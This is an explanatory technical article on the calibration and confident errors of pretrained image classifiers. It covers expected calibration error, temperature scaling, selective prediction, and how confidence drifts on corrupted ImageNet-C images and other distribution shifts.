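# Confident errors of large pretrained image models on hard and adversarially filtered images

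## What it means for an image model to be confidently wrong

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a list, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which also return a confidence, the probability from 0 to 1 that the network assigns to its top-ranked label. A wrong label at low confidence does limited harm because a person or a second system can check it, but one at 0.98 tends to go unchecked. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example in which a clinic sends only low-confidence images to a physician, so confident mistakes are not reviewed.

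A confident error is a wrong prediction made with high confidence. The cutoff for "high" is a convention, so any count of confident errors needs a stated threshold, such as 0.9. It is harder to judge whether a model makes too many of them, because even an ideal forecaster who assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of a hundred events should get about ten wrong.

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ labels outputs $K$ raw scores, or logits. For an image $x$ these are $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

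$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The predicted label is the one with the largest score, and the confidence is its probability, $\max_k p_k(x)$. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 for "dog", "wolf" and "fox" become probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Because the three probabilities must sum to 1, this classifier also divides them among dog, wolf and fox when shown a photograph of a teapot, and one of them can be close to 1. Confidence depends on how far apart the scores are. Doubling all three scores keeps "dog" first but raises its probability from 0.84 to 0.98.

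Training determines how far apart the network's scores are. It adjusts the weights to lower the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the true label, averaged over the training images. Once the network labels almost every training image correctly, this loss can still fall if the scores move further apart and the probabilities climb toward 1. Confidence therefore keeps rising when there is almost no training accuracy left to gain, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues pointed out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour pictures in 100 classes, the paper reported that test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log-likelihood on the test images got worse.

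### Pretrained, fine-tuned and zero-shot models

Pretraining is a first round of training on a very large general collection of images, before training on the task itself. In most research that task is ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Pretraining collections are larger, with 14.2 million images in 21,000 classes for ImageNet-21k and roughly 300 million in 18,291 for JFT-300. Engineers then fine-tune the network by keeping its weights, fitting a last layer with the right number of labels, and continuing training on images from the task. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tests a vision transformer that was pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet. A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of small patches, whereas older convolutional networks, such as the ResNet family, slide local filters across it.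 The paper also tests BEiT, which first learned without labels by filling in masked parts of pictures. With or without labels in pretraining, fine-tuning adjusts a model's scores, and the spread between them, to the same 1,000 labels on which researchers later test it.

A zero-shot model classifies images without having been trained on labeled examples for that task. The best-known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. One network, the image encoder, converts an image into a vector, and a second, the text encoder, does the same for text. Each training step compares every image with every text in a batch of $N = 32{,}768$ image-text pairs. Training raises the cosine similarity (the closeness in direction of two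 vectors) for the $N$ true pairs and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ false ones.

To make a classifier out of this, a user writes a caption for every label. *CHiLS* (2023) gives the standard template as "A photo of a {}", where the class name fills the gap. The text encoder converts the captions into vectors, and the program compares the new image with each of them. A softmax then turns the similarities into probabilities, as *CLIP-Lite* (2021) describes for a related model. The process uses no labelled ImageNet photographs. A user can add labels by writing more captions, and each new caption takes a little probability from the others.

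Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, too narrow a range for a softmax to produce confident answers, so CLIP multiplies them by a factor it learns during training. Radford and colleagues capped this factor at 100. At the cap, a lead of 0.03 in similarity becomes a lead of 3 in score, which makes the leading label about 20 times as probable as the other. Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated for a model of its accuracy, even though training tuned the factor for picking the right text out of a batch of thousands. That task gave no reason to expect that answers given with 0.9 confidence would be right 90% of the time on ImageNet.

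### Calibration and its usual measure

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of a hundred predictions at 0.8, eighty should be right. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted label, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence; the condition is

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

This is top-label calibration, since it concerns only the first-ranked label. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, explain that top-label calibration is a limited guarantee. If a model outputs probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it guarantees that the first label is right 40% of the time in the long run, but guarantees nothing about the two 0.3s. They also point out that calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that ignores the image and always reports how common each class is in the population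 is calibrated but nearly useless.

No finite test set contains enough predictions at exactly 0.8137 to check the condition there, so researchers group predictions of similar confidence into bins. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average absolute gap between accuracy and confidence over $M$ bins, weighted by the number of images in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

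Here $n$ is the number of test images, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and $\mathrm{acc}$ and $\mathrm{conf}$ are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. Suppose a classifier labels 100 images. It labels 60 of them with confidence 0.9 and gets 45 right, so its accuracy is 0.75 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. It labels the other 40 with confidence 0.6 and gets 24 right, so its accuracy is also 0.6 and the gap is 0. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

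A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. Perfect calibration is the diagonal, and an overconfident bin lies below it. (Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, a much broader survey of the field, has the two sides the wrong way round.)

The belief that newer and larger networks are more overconfident comes largely from Guo and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, they measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85% for LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, and 16.53% for a 110-layer ResNet, whose average confidence was far above its accuracy. Greater depth and width were both associated with higher ECE, as were batch normalization and weak weight decay, which were common in training at the time, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causes. The two networks they tested on ImageNet had ECEs of 5.5%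 and 6.3%.

The 2017 result holds for the convolutional networks of its day, on test images much like the training images, but it does not hold for image models in general. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models and found that some of the most accurate recent families, including vision transformers, were also among the best calibrated. In 2025, Hekler and colleagues found that three newer models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images.

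### Three quantities that come apart

Average overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy. For the hundred images above it is 0.78 − 0.69, or +0.09.

Error ranking is how well a model's confidence places right answers above wrong ones, whatever the actual confidence values. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

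The share of confident errors is the number of wrong predictions with confidence at or above the threshold, divided by the total number of predictions. At a threshold of 0.9, the share is 15 in 100 for the same images.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, use two hypothetical classifiers to show how far such measures can diverge. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is always 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. We can add a model C, which is right half the time and has a confidence of 0.99 when right and 0.92 when wrong.

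| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Average overconfidence | ECE | AUROC | Wrong at 0.9 or above, share of all predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 images above | 0.69 | 0.78 | +0.09 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 15% |
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 5% |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.48 | +0.08 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Model C | 0.50 | 0.955 | +0.455 | 0.465 | 1.00 | 50% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, and one in twenty of its predictions is a confident error. Confident errors therefore don't prove that a model is overconfident, since a calibrated model is wrong on 5% of the predictions it makes at 0.95 confidence. Model A's ranking is useless because its mistakes have the same confidence as its correct predictions. Model B has a very poor ECE but is the easiest of the three to use safely, since a user who ignores every prediction below 0.5 will never act on a mistake. Model C ranks its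 predictions exactly as well as B does, but half of its predictions are confident errors. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 would remove all of these errors, but a user would already need labelled images of the same kind to know to raise it.

The rate of confident errors also depends on the denominator. The 15 confident errors among the hundred images are 15% of all predictions, 25% of the 60 confident predictions and 48% of the 31 errors. A reader who isn't told which denominator was used can misjudge the rate by a factor of three.

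B's user is practicing selective prediction, in which the system answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the fraction of images it answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those images. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold is lowered. For a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 (the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100), Galil and colleagues report about 5% error at full coverage and about 0.5% at 80% coverage. Model A's error rate stays at 5% however much it abstains, while Model B's stays at zero up to 40% coverage and then climbs to 60% at full coverage.

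Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such curves with the curve for a perfect ordering, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If accuracy on the whole set is $a$, the perfect ordering has an accuracy of 1 up to coverage $a$ and of $a/c$ at any larger coverage $c$. In the example of the hundred images, at a coverage of 0.6, the system answers the 60 images with confidence 0.9 and gets 75% of them right. A perfect ordering of the same predictions would get 100%, so the 15 confident errors account for the whole shortfall of 25 points.

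Models differ considerably in how well their confidence separates correct answers from mistakes. Among the 523 ImageNet classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested, one vision transformer reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of images it was most confident about (a coverage of 47%). EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, never exceeded 95% at any coverage because too many of its mistakes were among its most confident answers. A smaller transformer with lower overall accuracy exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%. The models that best ranked their answers by confidence were not always the best calibrated.

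### Two weaknesses of ECE

The formula uses the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Hekler and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.094 for ConvNeXt on ImageNet and 0.038 for a vision transformer. ConvNeXt's larger ECE reflects underconfidence, because its accuracy of 86.2% was higher than its confidence. The invented classifier with the hundred images has nearly the same ECE, 0.09, but is overconfident.

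A model can look better calibrated on harder images even as it makes more errors. For example, a model with a confidence of 0.75 on every image and an accuracy of 0.85 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10. If its accuracy falls to 0.72 and its confidence to 0.70 on a harder test set, its ECE falls to 0.02, although it is wrong almost twice as often.

Average overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy. Unlike ECE, it shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so it belongs next to ECE in any comparison. However, overconfidence on some predictions can cancel out underconfidence on others. *UniJev* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about text as well as images. Its mean confidence was 0.753 and its accuracy was 0.792, so it was mildly underconfident overall. On image questions, about half of its predictions had a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95,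 and nearly all of these were right. On text questions, the few predictions above 0.95 were right only 70% of the time.

The other weakness is that ECE, when computed from a finite test set, is a biased estimate of the true calibration error. Minderer and colleagues distinguish two sources of bias, one that raises the estimate and one that lowers it.

Binning lowers the estimate because gaps between confidence and accuracy cancel when they have opposite signs within a bin. Model B is an extreme case. With ten equal bins, its two confidence values, 0.4 and 0.6, fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.40. With three equal bins, both fall into the middle bin and the ECE is 0.08.

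A small test set can show a higher ECE than a large one even when the model's calibration is the same. In a perfectly calibrated bin, the observed accuracy still differs from the confidence by chance, and ECE counts the absolute difference as error. With 100 equal bins, 40,000 test images give 400 per bin and 7,500 give 75. If the true accuracy is 0.5, the average chance difference is about 0.02 in a bin of 400 and about 0.046 in a bin of 75.

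The chance gap also depends on accuracy. For the squared gap in a bin with $n_i$ images, Minderer and colleagues derive a bias of

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\bigl(\mathrm{Var}[A] + \mathrm{Var}[C] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[C, A]\bigr)$$

where $A$ is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and $C$ is the confidence. The first term equals $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for a bin with accuracy $\alpha$. It is largest at one half and shrinks toward either end. In a bin of 25 images the average chance gap is about 0.08 at a true accuracy of 0.5 and 0.035 at 0.95. A more accurate model thus gets a lower ECE partly for free, at least above an accuracy of one half; on images so hard that accuracy drops below that, the first term works the other way.

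The derivation uses squared gaps, but the effect also appears in ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error for a family of ResNets called BiT and found a nearly straight line that sloped up or down depending on how many bins they used. One could therefore conclude from the same predictions that more accurate models are better calibrated or that they are worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues recommend reading ECE together with accuracy and checking it against scores that need no bins, such as the log-likelihood. Widmann and colleagues are more sceptical because an ECE estimate is random and ECE has no natural unit, so it is hard to say what a value of 0.03 means or whether 0.04 is meaningfully worse.

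Papers also group images into bins differently when they compute calibration error, so small differences between their published values carry little information. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, Hekler and colleagues used 15 bins with equal numbers of images, and Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of images.

### Temperature scaling

The most common repair for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose. It divides all the scores by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

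$$p_k^{(T)}(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 moves the scores closer together and lowers confidence, which approaches $1/K$ as $T$ grows, while a temperature below 1 raises confidence. Fitting finds the $T$ that gives the best log-likelihood on held-out labelled images, which takes a fraction of a second. In the 2017 experiments, adjusting this single number reduced the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.48% to 1.86%.

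Temperature scaling also lets researchers compare models with the average bias in their confidence removed. Minderer and colleagues compared three versions of one BiT model, pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the three versions had almost identical ECEs (0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185). More pretraining data made the models more accurate but had no consistent effect on their calibration.

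Dividing every score for an image by the same positive number, the temperature $T$, does not change which score is largest, so the predicted labels and accuracy stay the same. When there are only two classes, the order of confidence across images also stays the same. Confidence is then $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/T})$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores, and at any temperature a bigger gap means higher confidence.

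With three or more classes, confidence depends on the gaps between the top label's score and all the others. Rabanser and Papernot give an example of two images, the first with scores (−2, −3, −3) and the second with (0, −0.1, −3). At temperature $T=1$ their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, so the first image ranks higher. At $T=3$ they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second ranks higher. The higher temperature shifts probability to both runners-up in the first image, but only to the distant third label in the second. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) has a four-class case in which the ranking of three images changes both when the temperature drops to 0.3 and when it rises to 3.

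Researchers disagree somewhat about how much this matters in practice. Rabanser and Papernot argue that the reordering is negligible because any two images trade places only at isolated temperatures, but that doesn't seem to follow. Two images that trade places at $T=1.2$ remain in the new order at $T=1.5$, so the amount of reordering depends on how many pairs swap anywhere between $T=1$ and the fitted temperature. With a thousand classes, that number need not be tiny. Their experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved ECE and left the risk-coverage curve largely unchanged. But Galil and colleagues tested many more models on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and found that temperature scaling raised AUROC for most of them. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) deliberately uses the effect, choosing the temperature that gives the best risk-coverage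 curve instead of the best likelihood.

Either way, the gain in ranking is a by-product, and better calibration does not by itself help anyone decide which predictions to reject. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that another recalibration method, histogram binning, made AUROC worse because it replaces a continuous range of confidences with about ten values, which creates ties between right and wrong answers.

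### The harder images

Guo and colleagues assumed that the images used to fit the temperature and the images used for testing come from the same distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested on, and it can take several forms. Synthetic corruption uses an algorithm to add noise, blur, weather effects or compression to ordinary photographs, as in the test set ImageNet-C. Adversarial filtering keeps only unmodified photographs that a chosen model gets wrong, and ImageNet-A is the standard example. Spurious cues are backgrounds or surface textures that mislead a model because they usually go with another label, such as a beach behind a cow or elephant skin on a cat. Unusual viewpoints show a familiar object at an angle that is rare in training photographs, such as a chair on its side. Rare or unseen subtypes belong to a label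 the model has learned but look unlike its training examples, such as a bird species missing from the training images of a classifier that has the label "bird".

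## How confidence falls when images are corrupted

Most of what researchers know about confidence under distribution shift comes from one test set, ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced this set, which consists of ImageNet's validation photographs altered by 15 types of algorithmic corruption. The types fall into four groups. Noise includes the grain of a photograph taken in low light. Blur imitates a lens out of focus, frosted glass, a moving camera or a fast zoom. The weather group has snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness, and the digital group has altered contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted copies of each photograph. With one spare type per group, the full set of 19 types gives 95 copies.

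Every corrupted image has a clean version with the same label, so any change in a model's confidence between the two comes from the corruption and not from a different choice of photographs.

Hendrycks and Dietterich scored accuracy alone. Their main score divides a network's errors on each type of corruption by the errors of AlexNet, the first convolutional network to win the ImageNet competition. A second score counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

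$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\bigl(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\bigr)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\bigl(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\bigr)}$$

Here $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. A network with a low relative score degrades "more gracefully", in their phrase, even if it makes more errors in total. On the main score, averaged over the 15 types, a ResNet-50 had about 77% of AlexNet's errors, but on the relative score the ResNets were if anything worse than AlexNet. The ResNets made fewer mistakes on corrupted images mostly because they made fewer on all images. The same confusion between the level of a measure and its change under corruption came up in later work on confidence.

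### The 2019 result

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured confidence as well as accuracy. They described a good model as one whose predictions become less certain in step with its falling accuracy as images get worse, so that if it was calibrated on clean images, it stays calibrated on corrupted ones.

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was tested on 80 corrupted copies of the dataset (16 types of corruption at five severities). Accuracy and calibration both worsened as severity rose, for every method used to produce the confidences. The quartiles of expected calibration error (ECE) across the corrupted copies roughly indicate how large the miscalibration was.

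| ECE on corrupted ImageNet | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, removed almost half of the ECE at the lower quartile but only about a fifth at the upper one. An ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks, did much better. To check whether this was only because an ensemble is a bigger model, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network on CIFAR-10, which did not improve its calibration at medium or high severity.

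This became the standard view, and it was right about the networks of 2019. Those were ResNets trained from scratch on the task itself, but most models used since then were first pretrained on a much larger dataset.

### What changed with newer and larger models

Minderer and colleagues repeated the measurement in 2021 on a far larger scale, with 79 test sets, 75 of them from ImageNet-C, and 180 models from 16 families. The families included vision transformers (ViT), the BiT ResNets, CLIP, and MLP-Mixer, a network that uses neither convolutions nor attention. They fitted a temperature for each model on 10,000 clean validation images and tested on the other 40,000, excluding all corrupted copies of the images used for fitting.

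As in 2019, error and ECE generally rose with corruption severity. But ECE rose more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families, both before and after temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues judged that calibration decayed so slowly in some recent families that the loss of accuracy would matter more in practice.

Within most model families, the larger models had slightly higher ECE on clean photographs, which agrees with the older belief that big networks are overconfident. At higher corruption severity, the larger models were better calibrated than the smaller ones in most families, most clearly after temperature scaling. Some of that advantage may come from the estimation bias described earlier, which favours the more accurate model when accuracy is above one half.

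The small BiT model described earlier kept almost the same ECE across a 300-fold increase in pretraining data. A larger one, BiT-R101x3, showed no consistent trend. Its ECEs after temperature scaling were 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236, in order of increasing data. Minderer and colleagues also varied the amount of data and the length of training separately. More data made no significant difference to calibration when the number of training steps was fixed. Longer pretraining on the same data cut the larger model's classification error from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028. All of these measurements come from clean ImageNet, so they don't show whether more pretraining data slows the growth of overconfidence on corrupted images.

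Some large-scale pretraining does seem to help, compared with none. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or a new location for wildlife cameras. Classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. This is compatible with the BiT result, because even the smallest BiT collection had 1.3 million images.

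### Models whose calibration error falls

In 2025 Hekler and colleagues reported results that appeared to reverse the 2019 finding. They ran six networks on all 95 corrupted copies of ImageNet and averaged ECE over the 19 corruption types at each severity. In three of the networks, ECE fell as the corruption got worse.

| Model | Pretraining before ImageNet | ECE as severity rises |
|---|---|---|
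| ResNet-50 | none | rises |
| Swin-S3-B | none | rises |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | rises |
| BEiT-B/16 | ImageNet-22k, filling in masked patches | falls |
| EVA-S/14 | ImageNet-22k, filling in masked patches | falls |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-22k | falls |

(ImageNet-21k and ImageNet-22k are two names for essentially the same collection. Swin is a transformer that works through an image in shifting local windows.)

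Pretraining on that collection can't be the whole explanation, because the ViT was also pretrained on it and its ECE rose. The three newer models are all underconfident on clean images, as described earlier, which is why ConvNeXt had an ECE of 0.094 at 86.2% accuracy.

Their reliability diagrams showed that corruption raised confidence relative to accuracy in all six networks. The older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident. Among the newer ones, ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even at high severity, while the others became nearly calibrated or slightly overconfident. Hekler and colleagues attribute the falling ECE to the usual drift toward overconfidence, which partly cancels the initial underconfidence.

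### How underconfidence hides the shift

Two invented models, D and E, illustrate the cancellation. They are equally accurate on clean images and equally accurate on corrupted ones. The example assumes that each model is either only overconfident or only underconfident on a given set of images, so its ECE equals the average size of that error.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Average overconfidence | ECE |
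|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, clean | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| D, corrupted | 0.60 | 0.63 | +0.03 | 0.03 |
| E, clean | 0.86 | 0.89 | +0.03 | 0.03 |
| E, corrupted | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.15 | 0.15 |

Both models lose 26 points of accuracy but only 14 points of confidence, so their confidence rises 12 points relative to their accuracy. D starts 9 points underconfident and ends 3 points overconfident, so its ECE falls from 9 points to 3. E's ECE rises from 3 points to 15. The two models respond to corruption in the same way, but ECE alone would suggest that D copes well and E copes badly.

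D's ECE must also have reached zero somewhere between clean and corrupted, when the drift reached 9 points, and then risen again. A falling ECE curve may only mean that the test stopped before ECE began to rise.

Minderer and colleagues had seen the same pattern before 2025 in one of their model families, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, which was strongly underconfident on clean images and whose ECE fell as corruption severity rose. They warned that such models are not better calibrated in general, only biased towards a high level of shift. When they removed each model's initial bias by fitting a temperature on clean images, ECE rose with severity in every family, including EfficientNet-NoisyStudent.

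They traced the underconfidence to label smoothing, a training method that moves a little of the target probability from the true label to all the others, so training pushes the network's confidence less strongly toward 1. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only family in the comparison trained with label smoothing. In a separate experiment, they trained copies of EfficientNet-B4 with different amounts of smoothing. Before temperature scaling, a copy trained with some smoothing always had the lowest ECE, but the best amount depended on the severity of the corruption. After temperature scaling, the copy trained with no smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity.

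Experiments by Roschewitz and colleagues on real shifts fit this account. Among the training methods they compared, combining label smoothing with a second penalty on confident outputs gave the best raw calibration on shifted images. Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar images. One would expect both results if the methods mainly lower confidence everywhere.

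Cancellation may not be the only effect in the newer models. Hekler and colleagues also observed less drift in ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA than in the older networks. If so, the newer models' confidence falls more nearly in step with their accuracy, which would be a real improvement. An ECE curve combines this improvement with the effect of the starting point, so it cannot be used to separate the two.

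### Graceful degradation in signed terms

"Graceful degradation" should therefore describe how far confidence moves relative to accuracy. Write $a_s$ and $c_s$ for accuracy and mean confidence at severity $s$, with $s = 0$ for clean images, and $O_s = c_s - a_s$ for average overconfidence. The drift is

$$\Delta_s = O_s - O_0 = (a_0 - a_s) - (c_0 - c_s),$$

which is the accuracy lost minus the confidence lost. A model degrades gracefully, as far as its confidence goes, if $\Delta_s$ stays near zero while accuracy falls. D and E both have a drift of +0.12, and neither is graceful.

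Accuracy lost belongs beside the drift in any comparison, because a corruption that destroys more accuracy will usually take more confidence with it. (Matching on accuracy loss also makes different shifts comparable: in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) corruption cost 17.3 points of confidence and unseen subtypes only 9.9.)

One weakness of the drift is that it depends on how spread out a model's scores are to begin with. If a network's scores are so close together that its confidence is about 0.001 on every image, its confidence can barely fall. Its drift then equals its whole loss of accuracy, regardless of how its confidence would change at another temperature. Fitting a temperature on clean images first fixes this. Average overconfidence then starts near zero for every model, and the drift is the overconfidence that appears under corruption. Minderer and colleagues in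 effect did this, which makes their finding about ViT and MLP-Mixer more reliable than a falling curve of raw ECE.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, reported the signed gap between confidence and accuracy directly. They tested 16 image encoders, eight pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven on everyday photographs and one with random filters. They trained only a last layer on top of each frozen encoder for four land-image tasks, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five severities. On clean images, the two pretrained groups had mean ECEs of 0.034 and 0.038. The size of the signed gap cannot exceed ECE, so these models' average confidence started within about 4 points of their accuracy on average, with little underconfidence that could mask a later rise in overconfidence.

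Almost every encoder became overconfident, and more so with each step in severity. Confidence was least reliable where accuracy was lowest. Under cloud corruption, mean accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34 at severity 3 and 0.15 at severity 5, where ECEs ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Under motion blur, mean accuracy was still 0.66 at severity 3, and 13 of the 16 encoders had an ECE below 0.2.

The encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images drifted further than those pretrained on photographs. To find out why, Lehmann and colleagues compared the encoders' internal representations of clean and corrupted images. On a similarity scale that runs up to 1, the average was about 0.82 for the satellite and aerial group and 0.61 for the photograph group. If a representation hardly changes, neither do the scores computed from it, so confidence stays about the same even though the information needed for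 the right label is gone. They also counted images that were misclassified with confidence above 0.9 and whose representation had moved more than the median. These made up about 14% of the test images for the satellite and aerial group and 6% for the photograph group. They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, but it suggests how training a model to ignore disturbances might also keep its confidence from falling when they occur.

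Lehmann and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Minderer and colleagues on one point. In the 2021 study by Minderer and colleagues, the models with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on clean ImageNet were also the best on other test sets. Lehmann and colleagues found that the ranking of satellite image encoders by clean ECE barely predicted their ranking under cloud at severity 3, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The results probably differ partly because the 2021 models were far apart on clean images in both accuracy and calibration. The satellite encoders had such similar clean ECEs that their order on clean images may have been largely accidental.

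### Recalibrating on clean images

A network's calibration on clean images also determines whether temperature scaling helps on corrupted ones. If the network is overconfident on clean images, the fitted temperature lowers its confidence on all images. Corruption makes the network more overconfident, so the correction is in the right direction but too small. For the 2019 ResNet-50, temperature scaling improved ECE at every quartile, but by a shrinking proportion.

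For an underconfident network the fitted temperature raises confidence. Suppose it removes all 9 points of D's underconfidence on clean images and adds the same 9 points on corrupted ones. D is then perfectly calibrated on average at the start and 12 points overconfident under corruption, where without recalibration it would have been 3 points overconfident. (A real temperature does not add the same number of points everywhere; it changes middling confidences more than those near 1.)

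Hekler and colleagues found this effect when they fitted four recalibration methods on a tenth of the clean validation images. The methods were temperature scaling, a variant that mixes the scaled probabilities with the original ones and with a uniform guess, and two methods that fit a flexible curve from old confidence to new. On clean images, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and the ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021. Recalibration still worked well for the newer models at severities 1 and 2, but the benefit shrank quickly at higher severities.

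The clearest case was EVA, whose expected calibration error (ECE) at severities 4 and 5 was higher after any of the four recalibration methods than with no recalibration. Temperature scaling raised it by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5. Recalibration had removed the underconfidence that was offsetting EVA's drift toward overconfidence.

The flexible curves' advantage over temperature scaling also narrowed as severity rose. On clean images they did better in all six networks, but for the ViT at severity 5 both temperature methods beat them. A curve fitted closely to clean images presumably captures details that no longer hold on corrupted ones. Temperature scaling hardly changed Swin's calibration even on clean images, so Swin is apparently not uniformly overconfident or underconfident.

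### How far the corruption results reach

Hekler and colleagues tested one modestly sized model from each family. Five are the "small" or "base" versions of their designs, and the sixth is a ResNet-50. The 2021 study found that size matters under corruption, and it included a BiT with 937 million parameters, compared with about 26 million in a ResNet-50. Because the six models differ in architecture, pretraining and training recipe, comparing them cannot show which of these causes the underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues acknowledge this, and name regularization and data augmentation as possible causes alongside architecture and pretraining.

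The pattern did not hold in their follow-up study. They fine-tuned four of the architectures (ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT) on HAM10000, a set of 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions in seven classes. Then they applied 15 types of corruption, including some typical of clinical images, such as black corners or lettering. ECE rose with the error rate in every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE of the four, and BEiT's rose least.

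Hekler and colleagues conclude that ECE fell on ImageNet-C because of the training, especially extensive pretraining on similar pictures, and not the architecture. But the skin models also had large-scale pretraining; they differed in their fine-tuning and the kind of image. The masking argument is another possible explanation. If fine-tuning on skin lesions removed the initial underconfidence, corruption had none to offset and could only raise ECE. A signed gap for the clean skin images would help decide between the two explanations.

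The effect of corruption on calibration also varies between types of medical image. *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical image encoders, found that MedGemma and MedSigLIP still separated the diagnostic classes of corrupted skin images well, but their ECE rose by 0.113 and 0.094 respectively. On chest X-rays, no encoder's ECE rose by more than 0.038. Over 43 combinations, the loss of class separation and the loss of calibration had a correlation of 0.63, so one only roughly predicts the other.

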